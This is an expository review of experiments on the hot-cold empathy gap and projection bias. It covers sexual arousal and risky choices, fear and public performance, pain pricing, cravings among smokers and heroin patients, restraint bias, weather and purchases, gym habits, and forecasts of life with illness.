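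The study has two other weaknesses that are hard to resolve. The men worked at home, so nobody could check that they followed the instructions, and none reported climaxing by accident, although the researchers had expected a few to. The sample also included only male students willing to take part in a study of this kind.

An earlier, narrower experiment, *Effect of Sexual Arousal on Expectations of Sexual Forcefulness* (Loewenstein, Nagin and Paternoster, 1997), asked men how they would behave in a scenario involving date rape. Men who had been aroused by photographs of nude women expected to be more aggressive than men who had not. The experiment compared separate groups of men, and again the researchers observed no behaviour. It went further by asking the men to rate the likely costs and benefits of aggression, but these ratings didn't account for the effect of arousal.

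If arousal worked only by making men value sex more, their ratings of the benefits should explain at least part of their answers. They didn't, so arousal may have acted in another way, perhaps by switching on a drive that bypasses the weighing of costs and benefits. But people may be poor at reporting how much they value something, so the questionnaire may have missed a real change in value.

### Later tests of the arousal result

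Imhoff and Schmidt set out to repeat the 2006 experiment in a laboratory and to include women. They had 84 German students listen through headphones to either an erotic story or an account of someone's experiences with cats. The students then answered questions about sex and about non-sexual behaviour that people usually restrain for fear of disapproval. The researchers chose the sexual questions that had shown the largest shifts in 2006, leaving out those explicitly about date rape.

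The erotic story raised answers to the sexual questions and left the others unchanged, so arousal did not simply make people care less about what others think. The effect was similar in men and women. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 86 students, which replaced the cats with ordinary social encounters and put the questions in random order.

These results depend on which students are counted. The researchers excluded students in the erotic group who reported no arousal and students in the neutral group who reported some, a total of 16 in the first experiment and 19 in the second. With these exclusions, the effect on sexual answers was significant in both experiments (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02). With everyone included, the effect was barely significant in the first (p just under 0.05) and not significant in the second (p = 0.11).

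The exclusions are a problem because they undo the random assignment. They keep easily aroused people in the erotic group but remove them from the neutral group. If easily aroused people also give bolder answers about sex, the two groups would differ even if the stories had no effect. Imhoff and Schmidt make much the same objection to earlier studies that only compared more and less aroused people. But the full samples understate the effect of arousal, because the erotic stories did not arouse some listeners. The two full samples still give fairly good evidence of an effect, with a combined p of roughly 0.01.

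*Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Wellington, describes a replication with 91 men and women, who saw sexual video clips or took part in conditions meant to evoke anger, amusement or no particular feeling. It reports that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in 2006, and that impulsive people gave riskier answers. It also found that physiological measures of arousal did not match what people said about their own arousal, which is a problem for the other experiments because they measured arousal only by asking.

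*In the Heat of the Short-Term Moment* (Wisman and Thomas, 2023) describes four online experiments in which heterosexual men saw either erotic images or pictures of tropical birds or exciting sports. In three of the experiments, the men rated their interest in casual sex from 1 to 7, and those who had seen erotic images scored 0.8 to 1 point higher. In the second experiment, 53% of the men who had seen erotic images said they would prefer a one-night stand to a serious relationship, compared with 38% of the others, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. In the fourth, men chose a short-term fling with an average of 4.5 of ten pictured women after erotic images and 3.5 after the other pictures. The men's personality and whether they had a partner made no difference to the size of the effect.

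The table puts these shifts on one scale, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | People | Shift with everyone included | Shift after exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imhoff and Schmidt, first | 84 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Imhoff and Schmidt, second | 86 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Wisman and Thomas, first | 102 | 0.51 | No exclusions |
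| Wisman and Thomas, second | 140 | 0.49 | No exclusions |
| Wisman and Thomas, third | 156 | 0.62 | No exclusions |
| Wisman and Thomas, fourth | 160 | 0.41 | No exclusions |

On the same scale, answers to the five questions in 2006 about getting sex shifted by 0.6 to 1.4. The 2006 paper labels its measures of spread as standard deviations, but its p-values make sense only if those measures are standard errors, so this calculation treats them that way. The later effects are roughly half as large as those in 2006. The 2006 experiment may have overestimated the effect, as small experiments with striking results often do, or the later experiments may have aroused people less. Imhoff and Schmidt's first group of listeners rated their arousal at 32 out of 100 on average, whereas the Berkeley men had to reach 75 before they could answer any questions.

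The direction of the original result has held up. Arousal makes people say they are more willing to have casual, unusual or unprotected sex, and this seems to be true of women as well as men, although Imhoff and Schmidt also cite experiments that found no clear effect. Researchers have tested the questions about coercion much less. Imhoff and Schmidt left out the most explicit ones, and Wisman and Thomas asked about casual sex, so the evidence on coercion comes mainly from the 1997 and 2006 experiments.

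The evidence that people mispredict what they will do when aroused is weaker still. Wisman and Thomas asked men what they wanted "right now", so the men made no forecast, and none of these experiments compared a forecast with what the same person later did. The best evidence for misprediction remains the answers about condom use that 24 Berkeley men gave both when aroused and when not.

### Performing for money

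Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) observed actual behaviour in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*. They offered 61 students two dollars to tell a funny story in front of the class five days later. On the day, they asked again, and this time anyone who agreed had to do it.

Among the 30 students who decided in an ordinary mood, 10 agreed in advance to perform, but only 4 agreed on the day. Six backed out, and none switched the other way. The experiment compared each student's real choice with their earlier plan. Present bias could explain part of the change. A student would feel the embarrassment at once and spend the two dollars later, so an impatient student might agree to perform next week but refuse to perform now.

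The other 31 students watched 82 seconds of *The Shining*, a horror film, before deciding about the story, and only 2 of them agreed to perform. The first group saw the same clip after deciding. Impatience doesn't explain this result. The film had nothing to do with public speaking, and any fright would have worn off long before the performance. The students' feelings at the time changed their decision about a day when those feelings would be gone, much as hunger changed the Amsterdam workers' orders for the following week.

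The frightened students' forecasts were nearly right, since none of the 31 performed when the day came. But they were less willing on the day than the students who had decided calmly, 4 of whom performed, although both groups had seen the film by then and had five days to recover from it. Van Boven and colleagues think that the students' first answers influenced their second ones. If so, the frightened students' forecasts were accurate partly because refusing while afraid made them less willing to perform later. So few students were willing to perform at all that the frightened group also had little room to overestimate its courage.

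To test whether a frightening film simply makes people turn down requests, the researchers asked 82 other students whether they would dance in front of an audience for five dollars, and whether they would transcribe two interviews for the same sum. After the film, 12% were willing to dance, compared with 28% of those asked before it, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Willingness to transcribe hardly changed, at 45% after the film and 50% before. Both questions were hypothetical and the evidence is suggestive at best, but it points away from a general reluctance to agree to requests.

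In another experiment, 207 students listened to James Brown's "Sex Machine" and considered whether to dance to it alone, for three minutes, in front of their class of about 20. Some were really offered two dollars to do it, while others only imagined the offer, either straight away or after watching a film that provoked fear or anger.

| Situation | Would dance for $2 | Lowest price, on average |
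| --- | --- | --- |
| Real offer | 3% | $33.34 |
| Imagined offer, no film | 33% | $8.68 |
| Imagined offer after a frightening or angering film | 12% | $17.01 |

Different people made the real and the imagined choices in this experiment. People can overstate their courage in an imagined choice for reasons unrelated to a cold state. For instance, a student may say yes to look fun, knowing he won't have to dance. The films are again the better evidence, because they changed the answers without making the offer any more real. They closed about 70% of the gap in the share willing to dance, but only a third of the gap in dollars.

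The anger film also made students more reluctant, by about as much as the fear film did. This suggests that the films didn't work by changing people's attitude to risk, because fear generally makes people more cautious about risk and anger makes them less so, which should have made the angry students bolder. It seems that any unpleasant feeling can have this effect. In the projection model, people's forecasts may depend more on whether they feel bad in general than on which unpleasant emotion they feel.

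Van Boven and colleagues then tried to make people overconfident. They recruited 48 people on their way into a university gym and asked half of them before exercising, and half afterwards, to imagine dancing for five dollars. Of those asked before exercising, 50% said they would dance, compared with 79% of those asked afterwards. Earlier research had found that exercise lowers anxiety, but the researchers didn't measure anxiety in any of these experiments. Nobody in this one had to dance, so their view that the people who had exercised predicted less accurately is an inference from the other experiments.

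Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) studied the same question about other people in an earlier pair of experiments. In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, they offered students five dollars to mime or to dance, but told half of them that the offer was imaginary. Of the students with a real offer, 15% agreed to mime and 8% to dance, while 31% of those with an imaginary offer said they would do either. The researchers kept the real decisions private and called on only a few volunteers, so nobody would notice a refusal. Students therefore probably didn't agree, or claim they would, merely to avoid looking timid in front of the class.

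The students also guessed what share of others would dance if the offer were real. Those with an imaginary offer guessed 36%, as you'd expect if they judged others by themselves. Students who faced the real offer guessed 31%, nearly four times the true figure, even though they were in the same hot state as the people they were judging. So being in a cold state can't fully explain why people misjudge others. The researchers attribute the rest of the error to people's common belief that others are less easily embarrassed than they are, perhaps because people hide their embarrassment.

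Not every experiment has found an illusion of courage. In a 1980 study by Sherman, people underestimated how willing they would be to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the phone. Van Boven and colleagues reply that singing to a stranger by phone is less embarrassing than facing an audience, and that Sherman's callers asked for a favour, whereas their own experiments offered money. They didn't test either explanation, but the size of the illusion may depend heavily on the request.

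They also try to reconcile their results with the impact bias, in which people overestimate their future feelings. People can cope with an unpleasant prospect by playing it down or by getting out of it. They will expect to feel worse than they do if they forget that they can play it down, and they will expect to go through with things they later avoid if they forget that they can back out. This would explain why studies of feelings find overestimates and studies of behaviour find underestimates. The explanation could be tested by removing the option to back out, which these experiments didn't do, and seeing whether people then find the performance less awful than they expected.

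### Setting a price on pain

Cold water feels much the same to everybody, so it leaves less room for interpretation than embarrassment does. In the ice water experiment in *Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999), people rated the pain alike but set different prices for enduring it. Those who had never felt the cold were the most willing to endure it, but they are the weakest evidence of an empathy gap because they may have had too little information about the water.

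The people who had felt the cold a week earlier did have that information, but unlike those who had felt it moments earlier, they lacked a fresh feeling of it. In Van Boven and colleagues' summary, people who aren't in pain are more willing to expose themselves to it in future. This is a cold-to-hot gap in decisions.

This experiment has an advantage over the questionnaires on arousal because setting a price for pain is a decision rather than a rating. But it compares different people and includes no forecasts to compare with their later behaviour. It is also unclear whether the people with the freshest memory of pain set the right price. *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* (Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues, 2009) reports auctions in which people could buy relief from pain. What they paid depended on how much pain they had recently felt and how much cash they had in hand. If people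 have no stable price for pain, someone who has just taken her hand out of ice water may be asking too much, just as someone who last felt that pain a week ago may be asking too little.

Pain also changes choices unrelated to relieving it. In *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017), researchers applied heat to the forearms of 107 participants, who became more inclined to take a smaller sum of money immediately over a larger one later. So when people set a price while their hand still hurts, it may partly reflect a stronger wish for money now, which is unrelated to memory.

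A cleaner experiment would ask people to set a price a week after the sample, have them put their hands back in the water, and then let them change the price. Observing women who turned down anaesthesia before labour and asked for it once labour began comes close to this, because the same women chose both times and the pain was real.

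## Studies of craving in smokers and opioid users

If smokers and long-term heroin users misjudge what a craving will do to them, inexperience can't be the reason. Someone who has never put a hand in ice water may misjudge the pain because she doesn't know what it is like, but a person who smokes ten cigarettes a day lights more than 3,600 a year and has wanted one in every sort of mood. The heroin users know withdrawal just as well.

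### Smokers predicting a craving

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), Michael Sayette and colleagues studied 98 smokers. All smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting, according to Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008). In a first session, one group had a strong craving and stated how much money they would need to delay smoking in a second session, when they would be craving again. Another group made the same forecast when their craving was low. Both groups then attended the high-craving session. A third group attended only a high-craving session, so the researchers could check whether forecasting itself changed how much people wanted to smoke. To produce a strong craving, the researchers had smokers go 12 hours without a cigarette and then hold a lit one, according to the University of Pittsburgh's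 *Trouble Quitting?*

Smokers who made their forecast in the cold state valued smoking more in the second session than they had predicted. Those who made their forecast while craving did not underpredict. A fixed present bias can't explain the difference, because it would have distorted both groups' forecasts equally. The result is also easier to interpret than the one from Amsterdam, where even workers whose hunger hadn't changed abandoned their orders.

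But the two groups differed in experience as well as craving. The first had just been through a session much like the one they were forecasting, while the second had to imagine it. Smokers often go a night without a cigarette, but few have held a lit one they weren't allowed to smoke. Part of the error may therefore have come from a lack of information about an odd laboratory procedure.

Sayette's explanation is that smokers who aren't craving "fail to appreciate just how powerful their cravings will be", apparently because they forget how strong earlier ones were. According to the University of Pittsburgh's account, most smokers aren't craving a cigarette when they decide to quit. If so, most make that decision when they are likely to underestimate the cravings they will face.

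### Heroin users and the price of an extra dose

A team at the University of Vermont and elsewhere, including Loewenstein, found a way to compare the same people in both states repeatedly. Their patients were dependent on heroin and took buprenorphine, a substitute that prevents withdrawal. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002) describe the dosing in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*. A clinic can give several days' doses at once. Four days' worth prevents withdrawal for four days, but five days' worth lasts no longer, so patients have mild symptoms by the fifth day. They feel better within two hours of the next dose. Researchers can choose which state a patient answers in by asking questions just before or some time after that dose.

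Badger and the same five colleagues used this to measure the empathy gap. Jarrett (2007) describes the experiment in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. For eight weeks, 13 patients made real choices between various sums of cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine to be taken five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Patients who had just had their regular dose valued the extra one at a median of $35, compared with $60 for patients still waiting for theirs.

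Both prices were for the same dose at the same future time, and the patients knew they would be in withdrawal by then. They had also been through the cycle before, so the objection that the procedure was unfamiliar is much weaker here than for the smokers.

These prices give a rough minimum for α, the weight people put on their present tastes. Suppose the right price is $60 for a dose taken in withdrawal and v for a dose taken when sated. Then 35 = (1 − α) × 60 + α × v, so α = 25 / (60 − v). Patients can turn down an extra dose, so v can't be negative and α is at least 0.42. If v is $20, α is 0.63. The hunger experiments suggested an α of about a third. With only 13 patients, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that years of craving had made the patients better at predicting their tastes than office workers choosing a snack.

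When patients in withdrawal chose between cash and an extra dose that they could have at once, they valued the dose at $75, which was $15 more than they valued a dose in five days. They would be just as short of the drug in five days, so the difference can't come from misjudging a change of state. It looks like impatience. If $75 is the true value of a dose in withdrawal, the sated patients' error was larger than the comparison with $60 suggests.

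### Impatience for heroin and for money

Giordano and colleagues measured that impatience directly in 13 patients over eight sessions, four before the dose and four after it. The patients chose between an imaginary reward later and one now. The researchers lowered the immediate amount step by step, from 100% of the later one to 0.1%, to find the amount at which each patient valued the two equally. The delays ranged from one week to 25 years, and the later rewards were $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, or as much heroin as each patient thought those sums would buy.

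Ainslie's hyperbolic formula fitted the answers well once the researchers multiplied the delay by a constant, k, which is larger for more impatient people. The table gives the delay at which $1,000, or $1,000 worth of heroin, had lost half its value. The last column shows what the reward would be worth now if it came in a year, calculated with the formula.

| Reward | State when choosing | Delay that halves its value | Present value if it comes in a year |
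| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Sated | 62 weeks | $540 |
| Money | In withdrawal | 33 weeks | $390 |
| Heroin | Sated | 21 weeks | $290 |
| Heroin | In withdrawal | 12 weeks | $190 |

Mild withdrawal nearly doubled the rate at which patients discounted both rewards. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated their symptoms 3.6 on average before the dose and 2.4 after it. Their pupils, which opioids shrink, were also wider before the dose, so the researchers didn't have to rely on patients' own reports.

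The result also strengthens the case that Badger's patients misjudged their future state. Withdrawal makes people discount a later dose more steeply, so it should have lowered the price that patients in withdrawal put on a dose five days away. They put a higher price on it, so impatience can't have produced the gap and may have narrowed it.

A single utility function can easily explain the heroin result. Heroin is worth more to someone in withdrawal, so she should want it now rather than in a year, when she may not be in withdrawal. The money result is harder to explain, because under Loewenstein's tighter formula a craving makes people impatient only for whatever relieves it. Patients may have been thinking of the heroin they could buy. Giordano and colleagues reply that patients would then have discounted the two equally, whereas they discounted heroin two to three times as steeply. This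 rules out money as a perfect stand-in for heroin but, as they concede, not as a partial one. A patient who would spend half the money on heroin and half on rent would produce much the same pattern.

The instructions also complicate the results, because the researchers asked patients to choose as they would have before treatment, when they were using heroin. Even the sated patients were therefore trying to put themselves into a hot state, and some of the difference between the two sets of answers may reflect how well they managed it.

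Another 13 people started the study but dropped out or failed the urine tests for opioids. Giordano and colleagues argue that this group would have answered similarly, because they were about the same age, had been dependent for about as long and had used a similar amount of heroin. This argument is weak, because they had used 7 bags a day on average and the included patients 5, though the sample was too small to confirm that difference, and because some of them left the study after taking heroin. The results therefore leave out the people who give in most easily. Badger's results may leave them out too, since both studies had 13 patients and lasted eight weeks, and the patients may have been the same people.

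### Confidence and temptation

Misjudging a craving does the most harm when it leads people to expose themselves to situations that trigger it. Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt call people's tendency to overestimate their control over impulses the restraint bias, and they tested its consequences in *The restraint bias* (2009). An earlier version appears in Nordgren's doctoral thesis, *Thinking about Feeling* (2007).

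In the thesis, 72 students in Amsterdam memorised nine-digit numbers, either five times or 30 times. Those who did it five times were less tired and more confident that they could overcome mental fatigue. They planned to leave 59% of the next semester's studying until the last week, compared with 53% in the tired group. Fatigue therefore affected the students' plans, but the result doesn't show which plan was better.

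The other experiment did observe what people did afterwards. The researchers stopped students on their way in or out of a cafeteria, asked them to rank seven snacks and let them take one away. Any student who brought the snack back uneaten a week later could keep it and received four euros. Students who were leaving had just eaten, and they were more confident in their self-control. They were more likely to take a snack that they ranked first or second, and more likely to eat it during the week. The hungry students tended to choose something they liked less, and more of them earned the money. Eating the snack was probably a mistake, because leaving it alone for a week would have earned enough to buy several.

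In both of these experiments, the participants' confidence came from being rested or full, so something else about those states might have caused the behaviour. *Step away from the cookie jar!* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a third experiment, which changed confidence directly. Researchers gave student smokers a fake test of impulse control and told some of them that they had a lot of it. All the students then had to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking, and could earn more by making the task harder for themselves. Those who believed they had strong self-control were more likely to hold a cigarette throughout the film instead of leaving it on the desk, and were more likely to smoke. This is good evidence that overconfidence can cause a lapse, although the researchers created that overconfidence.

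The fourth study followed 55 people from a programme for quitting smoking who had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. Those who were more confident in their impulse control planned to make less effort to avoid temptation, such as the company of other smokers, and were more likely to have relapsed four months later. The study did not manipulate confidence, so the relapses could have another cause. For example, people who don't much mind whether they smoke again may both claim to have no trouble with temptation and go out with smokers.

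People may also relapse without having misjudged any single craving. *Ex-smokers who relapse may simply be tired of the effort* (Addiction, 2025) presents a survey study by Yong and colleagues that points to fatigue from staying off cigarettes. An ex-smoker could predict every craving correctly, resist most of them, and still tire of resisting. This fits models in which willpower runs down with use, and it suggests also asking ex-smokers how long they expect to keep resisting.

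Lowering smokers' confidence may not help them quit. Nordgren found that smokers craving a cigarette were less confident that they could quit than smokers who had just had one, and therefore had less intention of trying. He also cites research in which confidence helped people to stop. Overconfidence may therefore lead a smoker who isn't craving a cigarette to try quitting, but it may also lead her to go to a bar full of smokers a month later.

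### What experience teaches

Nordgren writes that the empathy gap seems "impervious to learning and experience". Part of his evidence is a 1994 study by Lynch and Bonnie, who asked high school students whether they would still be smoking in five years. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% expected to still be smoking, but 43% were. Of those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to be, but more than 70% were.

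The heavier smokers were twice as likely to expect to go on smoking, so they had learned something, but their forecast was off by 40 percentage points, compared with 28 for the lighter smokers. These figures don't show whether they had misjudged their cravings. Some may have meant to quit but put it off every month out of impatience, and others may have gone on smoking because their friends did.

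Better evidence comes from Nordgren's experiments on how people explain their past behaviour. In one, the researchers asked people in a cold state to judge as if they were in the hot one, but the participants still gave the hot state too little weight. If they had merely failed to think of the hot state, the instruction should have helped. Nordgren takes this as support for Loewenstein's view that people can't bring back a past feeling at will.

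On this view, experience teaches people facts about their own behavior. A smoker can learn that she always smokes at parties, just as she could learn it about a friend, and decide to stay at home without having to feel the craving in advance. The ex-smokers who planned to avoid other smokers may have done the same. But Giordano's patients, who had used heroin for an average of twelve years, apparently had not learned to price a dose correctly when they didn't need it.

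Nordgren's claim is therefore too strong. Badger's patients show that long experience doesn't remove the error. To show that experience makes no difference, researchers would have to compare people with more and less of it, or check whether the gap narrowed over the eight weeks. Nordgren and Badger's team also both conclude that beginners must underestimate addiction even more than long-term users do. This is plausible but needs the same caution, because a beginner who has never felt the craving may rely on other people's warnings, which could be more accurate than an addict's memory.

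### Smokers and addicts who restrict themselves

Nordgren retells a story about the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who would hire porters after a heavy night of opium to keep him out of the opium dens by force. When the craving returned, he hired other porters to scare off the first ones. Coleridge predicted his craving correctly and paid for protection against it, then paid to remove that protection once the craving came, which would make it easier to believe in separate drives. But the story is only an anecdote, and present bias would explain it equally well, because opium gives its pleasure at once and does its harm later.

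The closest experiment is one on sexual arousal in Nordgren's thesis. It offered men €500 to go three weeks without sex or masturbation, supposedly for research on fertility. They had to choose a fee of up to €30 to pay if they failed. Among the 54 men who were interested, those who had just watched a fashion show chose €5.37 on average, and those who had watched an erotic film chose €7.63. A man who expected to do whatever he thought best would have no reason to choose more than zero, so both groups may have wanted some commitment. However, the researchers had also told the men that the money would cover expenses, so some may have picked a sum that seemed fair.

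The aroused men chose the larger penalty, seemingly because feeling the desire made them realize how hard the three weeks would be. If arousal had switched on a drive that controlled their choices, they would probably have avoided committing themselves. The hungry students who took a snack they didn't much like behaved in the same way. But the hunger and arousal were fairly mild, and neither choice required anyone to go without anything at that moment, so a drive that responds only to what is immediately available could still exist.

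People who enter treatment for addiction also accept restrictions. Giordano's patients agreed to supervised urine tests and had to leave the study if they failed two. Half of the 26 who began dropped out or failed. Some had probably overestimated their restraint, but others may have known the odds and thought the attempt worthwhile. Nobody recorded their forecasts, so we can't distinguish the two groups.

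Smokers may be less aware than other people of the need to commit to a choice in advance. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* compares smokers' and non-smokers' choices about money. It links smokers' poorer insight into their own decisions to lower sensitivity to the risk that they will change their minds. The smokers could smoke beforehand, so the experiment concerns only their judgment in a cold state.

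A deposit contract would offer a more direct test. A smoker deposits her own money and loses it if a later test finds that she has smoked. Signing shows that she doesn't fully trust her later self, but not that she has judged the craving correctly. If she loses the money, she may have foreseen a struggle but underestimated it, much like the patients who priced a dose at $35. A researcher would need to ask her, when she signs, how likely she thinks she is to succeed. Even if signers as a group predicted their success rate exactly, they could still have signed because of present bias.

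A useful study would vary how strongly smokers are craving when they sign a deposit contract. If present bias is fixed, this should make no difference. Nordgren's results suggest that fewer smokers would be willing to try quitting while they crave a cigarette, but that those who were willing would deposit more.

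## Purchase records, gym attendance and patients' choices

Few of the experiments described so far had more than about 200 participants, and most participants knew they were being studied. Shops and hospitals keep records of far more people, who are spending their own money or deciding about their own bodies. But nobody measures how these people feel. A researcher with sales records has to use the temperature on the day of an order to guess how cold the customer felt, although the customer may have ordered from a warm kitchen. With patients, researchers usually infer how they feel from the diagnosis.

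Guesses like these normally make an effect look smaller than it is, because the "cold" group includes people who were warm. But weather also affects what people notice and what weather they expect next month, and a researcher can mistake either effect for a change in taste.

### Clothes, cars and cinema tickets

Shoppers may have good reasons to buy more gloves on cold days, since the weather may remind them that their old gloves have holes or persuade them that winter has come early. To look for mistaken purchases, *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) examined what customers sent back. It estimates that customers were 3.95% more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature was 30°F (17°C) lower on the day they ordered it. If they normally returned 20 orders in every 100, that would mean about 21 returns.

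Returns are informative because they show a customer changing her mind. Suppose a jacket costs $150 and she will wear it on 60 days. Wearing it is worth $2 to her on an average day and $5 on a bitterly cold one, so its true value is about $120. Let α, the weight she puts on her present tastes, be one third, roughly what the hunger experiments suggested. On a bitterly cold day she expects each day's wear to be worth ⅔ × $2 + ⅓ × $5 = $3, or $180 in all, so she orders the jacket. If it arrives on an average day, she correctly values it at about $120 and sends it back. She keeps it if the weather is bitterly cold again, because she repeats her mistake, or if returning it is more than $30 worth of trouble. Returns therefore reveal only some of the mistakes.

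A customer who correctly took a cold day as a sign of a cold winter would have more use for the jacket and no extra reason to return it, so the return figures are evidence against the idea that people were simply learning from the weather. They are weaker evidence against the idea that cold days attract different customers, such as people who rarely order from catalogues and are bad at guessing their size. Researchers can test for that by comparing the same person's orders on warm and cold days.

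Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. On a freezing day a customer notices the warm lining, and when the parcel arrives in milder weather she notices the price. Her tastes may not have changed, and she may not have misjudged them. Like projection bias, this explanation implies that she will regret the purchase.

In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle sales. Whether people bought a convertible or a four-wheel drive depended heavily on the weather at the time. A car lasts for years, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from one sunny afternoon about how often she will be able to drive with the roof down.

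Sensible buyers could still produce part of this pattern. Someone who has long wanted a convertible may wait for a fine Saturday to buy it, and a fine day is also the best time to test-drive one. If timing were the whole explanation, a sunny week would only bring forward sales from the following weeks, and dealers would sell no more convertibles over the year. Busse and colleagues also list attention, which they call salience, and present bias among the possible psychological causes. A buyer with present bias would give extra weight to the sunny drive home.

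In *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets*, Buchheim and Kolaska studied advance online orders for an outdoor cinema. Each ticket is for a particular showing, so the weather at the time of purchase should matter only as a hint about the weather at the showing, and a forecast gives a much better hint. Orders still depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase, and the rational explanations the researchers considered couldn't fully account for this.

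Buyers may have expected the sunshine to last. They may have known that Saturday would be cool but underestimated how much they would mind. Or the sunshine may have reminded them of the cinema, leading some to make a good purchase they would otherwise have forgotten. The cinema could separate the first two explanations by showing the evening's forecast beside the order confirmation button. This should help buyers who expect the sun to last but do little for those who misjudge how cold they will feel.

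Which of the three explanations is right hardly matters to shops, since all three lead to the same sales. It matters more for deciding whether these are cases of a hot-cold empathy gap at all. Feeling cold is a visceral state, but a customer who looks out at the snow from her sofa isn't feeling cold, and a man who visits a showroom on a pleasant day isn't in a visceral state in any strong sense. The purchase records are good evidence that passing conditions affect lasting decisions, but weaker evidence that a bodily feeling is responsible.

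### Paying people to go to the gym

Loewenstein and colleagues also treat habit as a state. If they are right, someone who never exercises should underestimate how much more willing she would be to exercise once it became a habit.

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) tested this with 120 students and staff at Berkeley who did not go to a gym regularly. Everyone received $25 for going once, so that they all knew where the gym was and how the lockers worked. The researchers then offered half of them $100 for going twice a week for four weeks, and 80% of those who stayed in the study earned it. Just before the paid month and again just after it, both groups forecast how often they would go in each of five later weeks. The gym's card readers recorded how often they went.

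People have little reason to be careful when they predict how often they will go to the gym, so Acland and Levy also asked them to choose between sums of money and a coupon that paid between $1 and $7 for each visit in a certain week. Someone who values a $2 coupon at $6 presumably expects to go about three times. The method is imperfect because the coupon gives people a reason to go, which changes the behaviour they are predicting. But the values people put on the coupons implied forecasts close to the ones they stated directly.

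In the two months after the payments stopped, the paid group went 0.188 more times a week than the other group, which was about double the average attendance. The difference largely disappeared after the winter break. Before the paid month, the paid group had apparently not expected this increase. In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy calculated that the habit made each visit worth an extra $2.60 to people, who had foreseen only $0.16 of it. That is 6%, so α was 0.94, far above any of the estimates for hunger.

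März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that the result rested on misreported estimates. The correct estimates do not confirm that a habit formed. On his account, people were right not to predict a habit, so the 0.94 is not evidence of a prediction error. Even as first reported, the result was fragile, because the increase was only about twice its standard error.

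If März is right, the forecasts that people made after the paid month need explaining instead. By then the unpaid group had cut its forecasts for weeks without a coupon by 0.42 visits, perhaps because the semester had turned out busier than expected. The paid group had hardly changed its forecasts, although it had formed no habit that would justify this, so its members may have been projecting a month of frequent visits onto the weeks ahead. That would be projection bias in the opposite direction from the one Acland and Levy reported. But this is a guess about a single difference between the groups, which was only just significant.

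A larger trial supports März's conclusion. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* describes an experiment on 836 new members of a private gym. Some were offered a reward of $30 or $60 for going at least nine times in their first six weeks. The rewards raised attendance moderately in those weeks and had no effect afterwards. However, Charness and Gneezy, whose experiment Acland and Levy were repeating, found a much larger lasting increase of 0.64 visits a week. März also found a habit in his own field experiment, *Does Loss Aversion Beat Procrastination?* (2017), but only among people who would lose money by staying away, not among those who would earn the same money by going.

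People still overestimated how often they would go to the gym. Before the paid month, Acland and Levy's participants predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they went on to make, and after it they predicted between 2 and 4 times as many. The new members in the larger trial were also far too confident. Acland and Levy explain this by present bias that people only partly recognise. For example, someone who counts everything after the present at 70% of its value might believe that she will count it at 90% in future. She therefore expects that she will go out in the rain to exercise when the time comes. She also sees little need for help, which may be why participants didn't seem to value the coupons as a way of making themselves go.

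Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) provide better evidence about habits from people's phone use. They paid people for a limited time to use social media less, and the reduction lasted after the payments ended. People also used social media much less when they could set limits on their own future screen time. Using a model, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Their evidence suggests that people give little thought to habit formation. This differs somewhat from the mistake Loewenstein and colleagues describe, because someone may know that scrolling is habit-forming but not think about it when she picks up her phone.

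### Forecasts of life with an illness

Illness can last for years, giving people time to get used to it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study that asked healthy people to rate life on long-term dialysis, in which a machine does the work of failed kidneys. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), they rated it 0.39. Dialysis patients rated their own lives 0.56. In a 1990 study, people without a colostomy (an operation that brings the bowel out through the abdomen) predicted they would rate life with one 0.80, while patients who had one rated it 0.92.

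Loewenstein and colleagues think that healthy people underestimate how far they would adapt to dialysis. The state in this case is what a person is used to. Someone used to good health imagines dialysis as a loss and assumes that feeling would last for all the years that follow. People in a cold state usually underestimate how strongly they will feel in a hot one, while healthy people overestimate how bad they would feel on dialysis. In both cases, people's predictions are biased towards how things look to them now.

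Ratings like these can affect treatment decisions. Suppose someone has to choose between two years in perfect health and four years on dialysis. If she rates dialysis at 0.39, the four years are worth 1.56 healthy years to her, and she chooses the two years in perfect health. If she rates it at 0.56, they are worth 2.24 healthy years, and she chooses dialysis. Someone who refuses dialysis in advance may therefore be refusing a life she would later want.

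Patients and healthy people may just be using the scale differently. A patient may rate herself against other patients, or against how she felt in the first terrible weeks, and give 0.56 to a life that a healthy person would rate 0.39. Loewenstein and colleagues call this a "pervasive and important caveat". They respond that when researchers get healthy people to think carefully about adaptation, their ratings move closer to patients'. This is suggestive, but people asked to think about adaptation may also guess the answer the researcher wants.

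Their other reply is more convincing. Cohn asked people what share of the time paraplegics and lottery winners would be in a good, neutral or bad mood one month and one year after the event. People who didn't know any paraplegics or lottery winners gave about the same answer for both dates, while those who knew one predicted a large change over the year. Asking about shares of time leaves less room for people to differ in how they use a scale.

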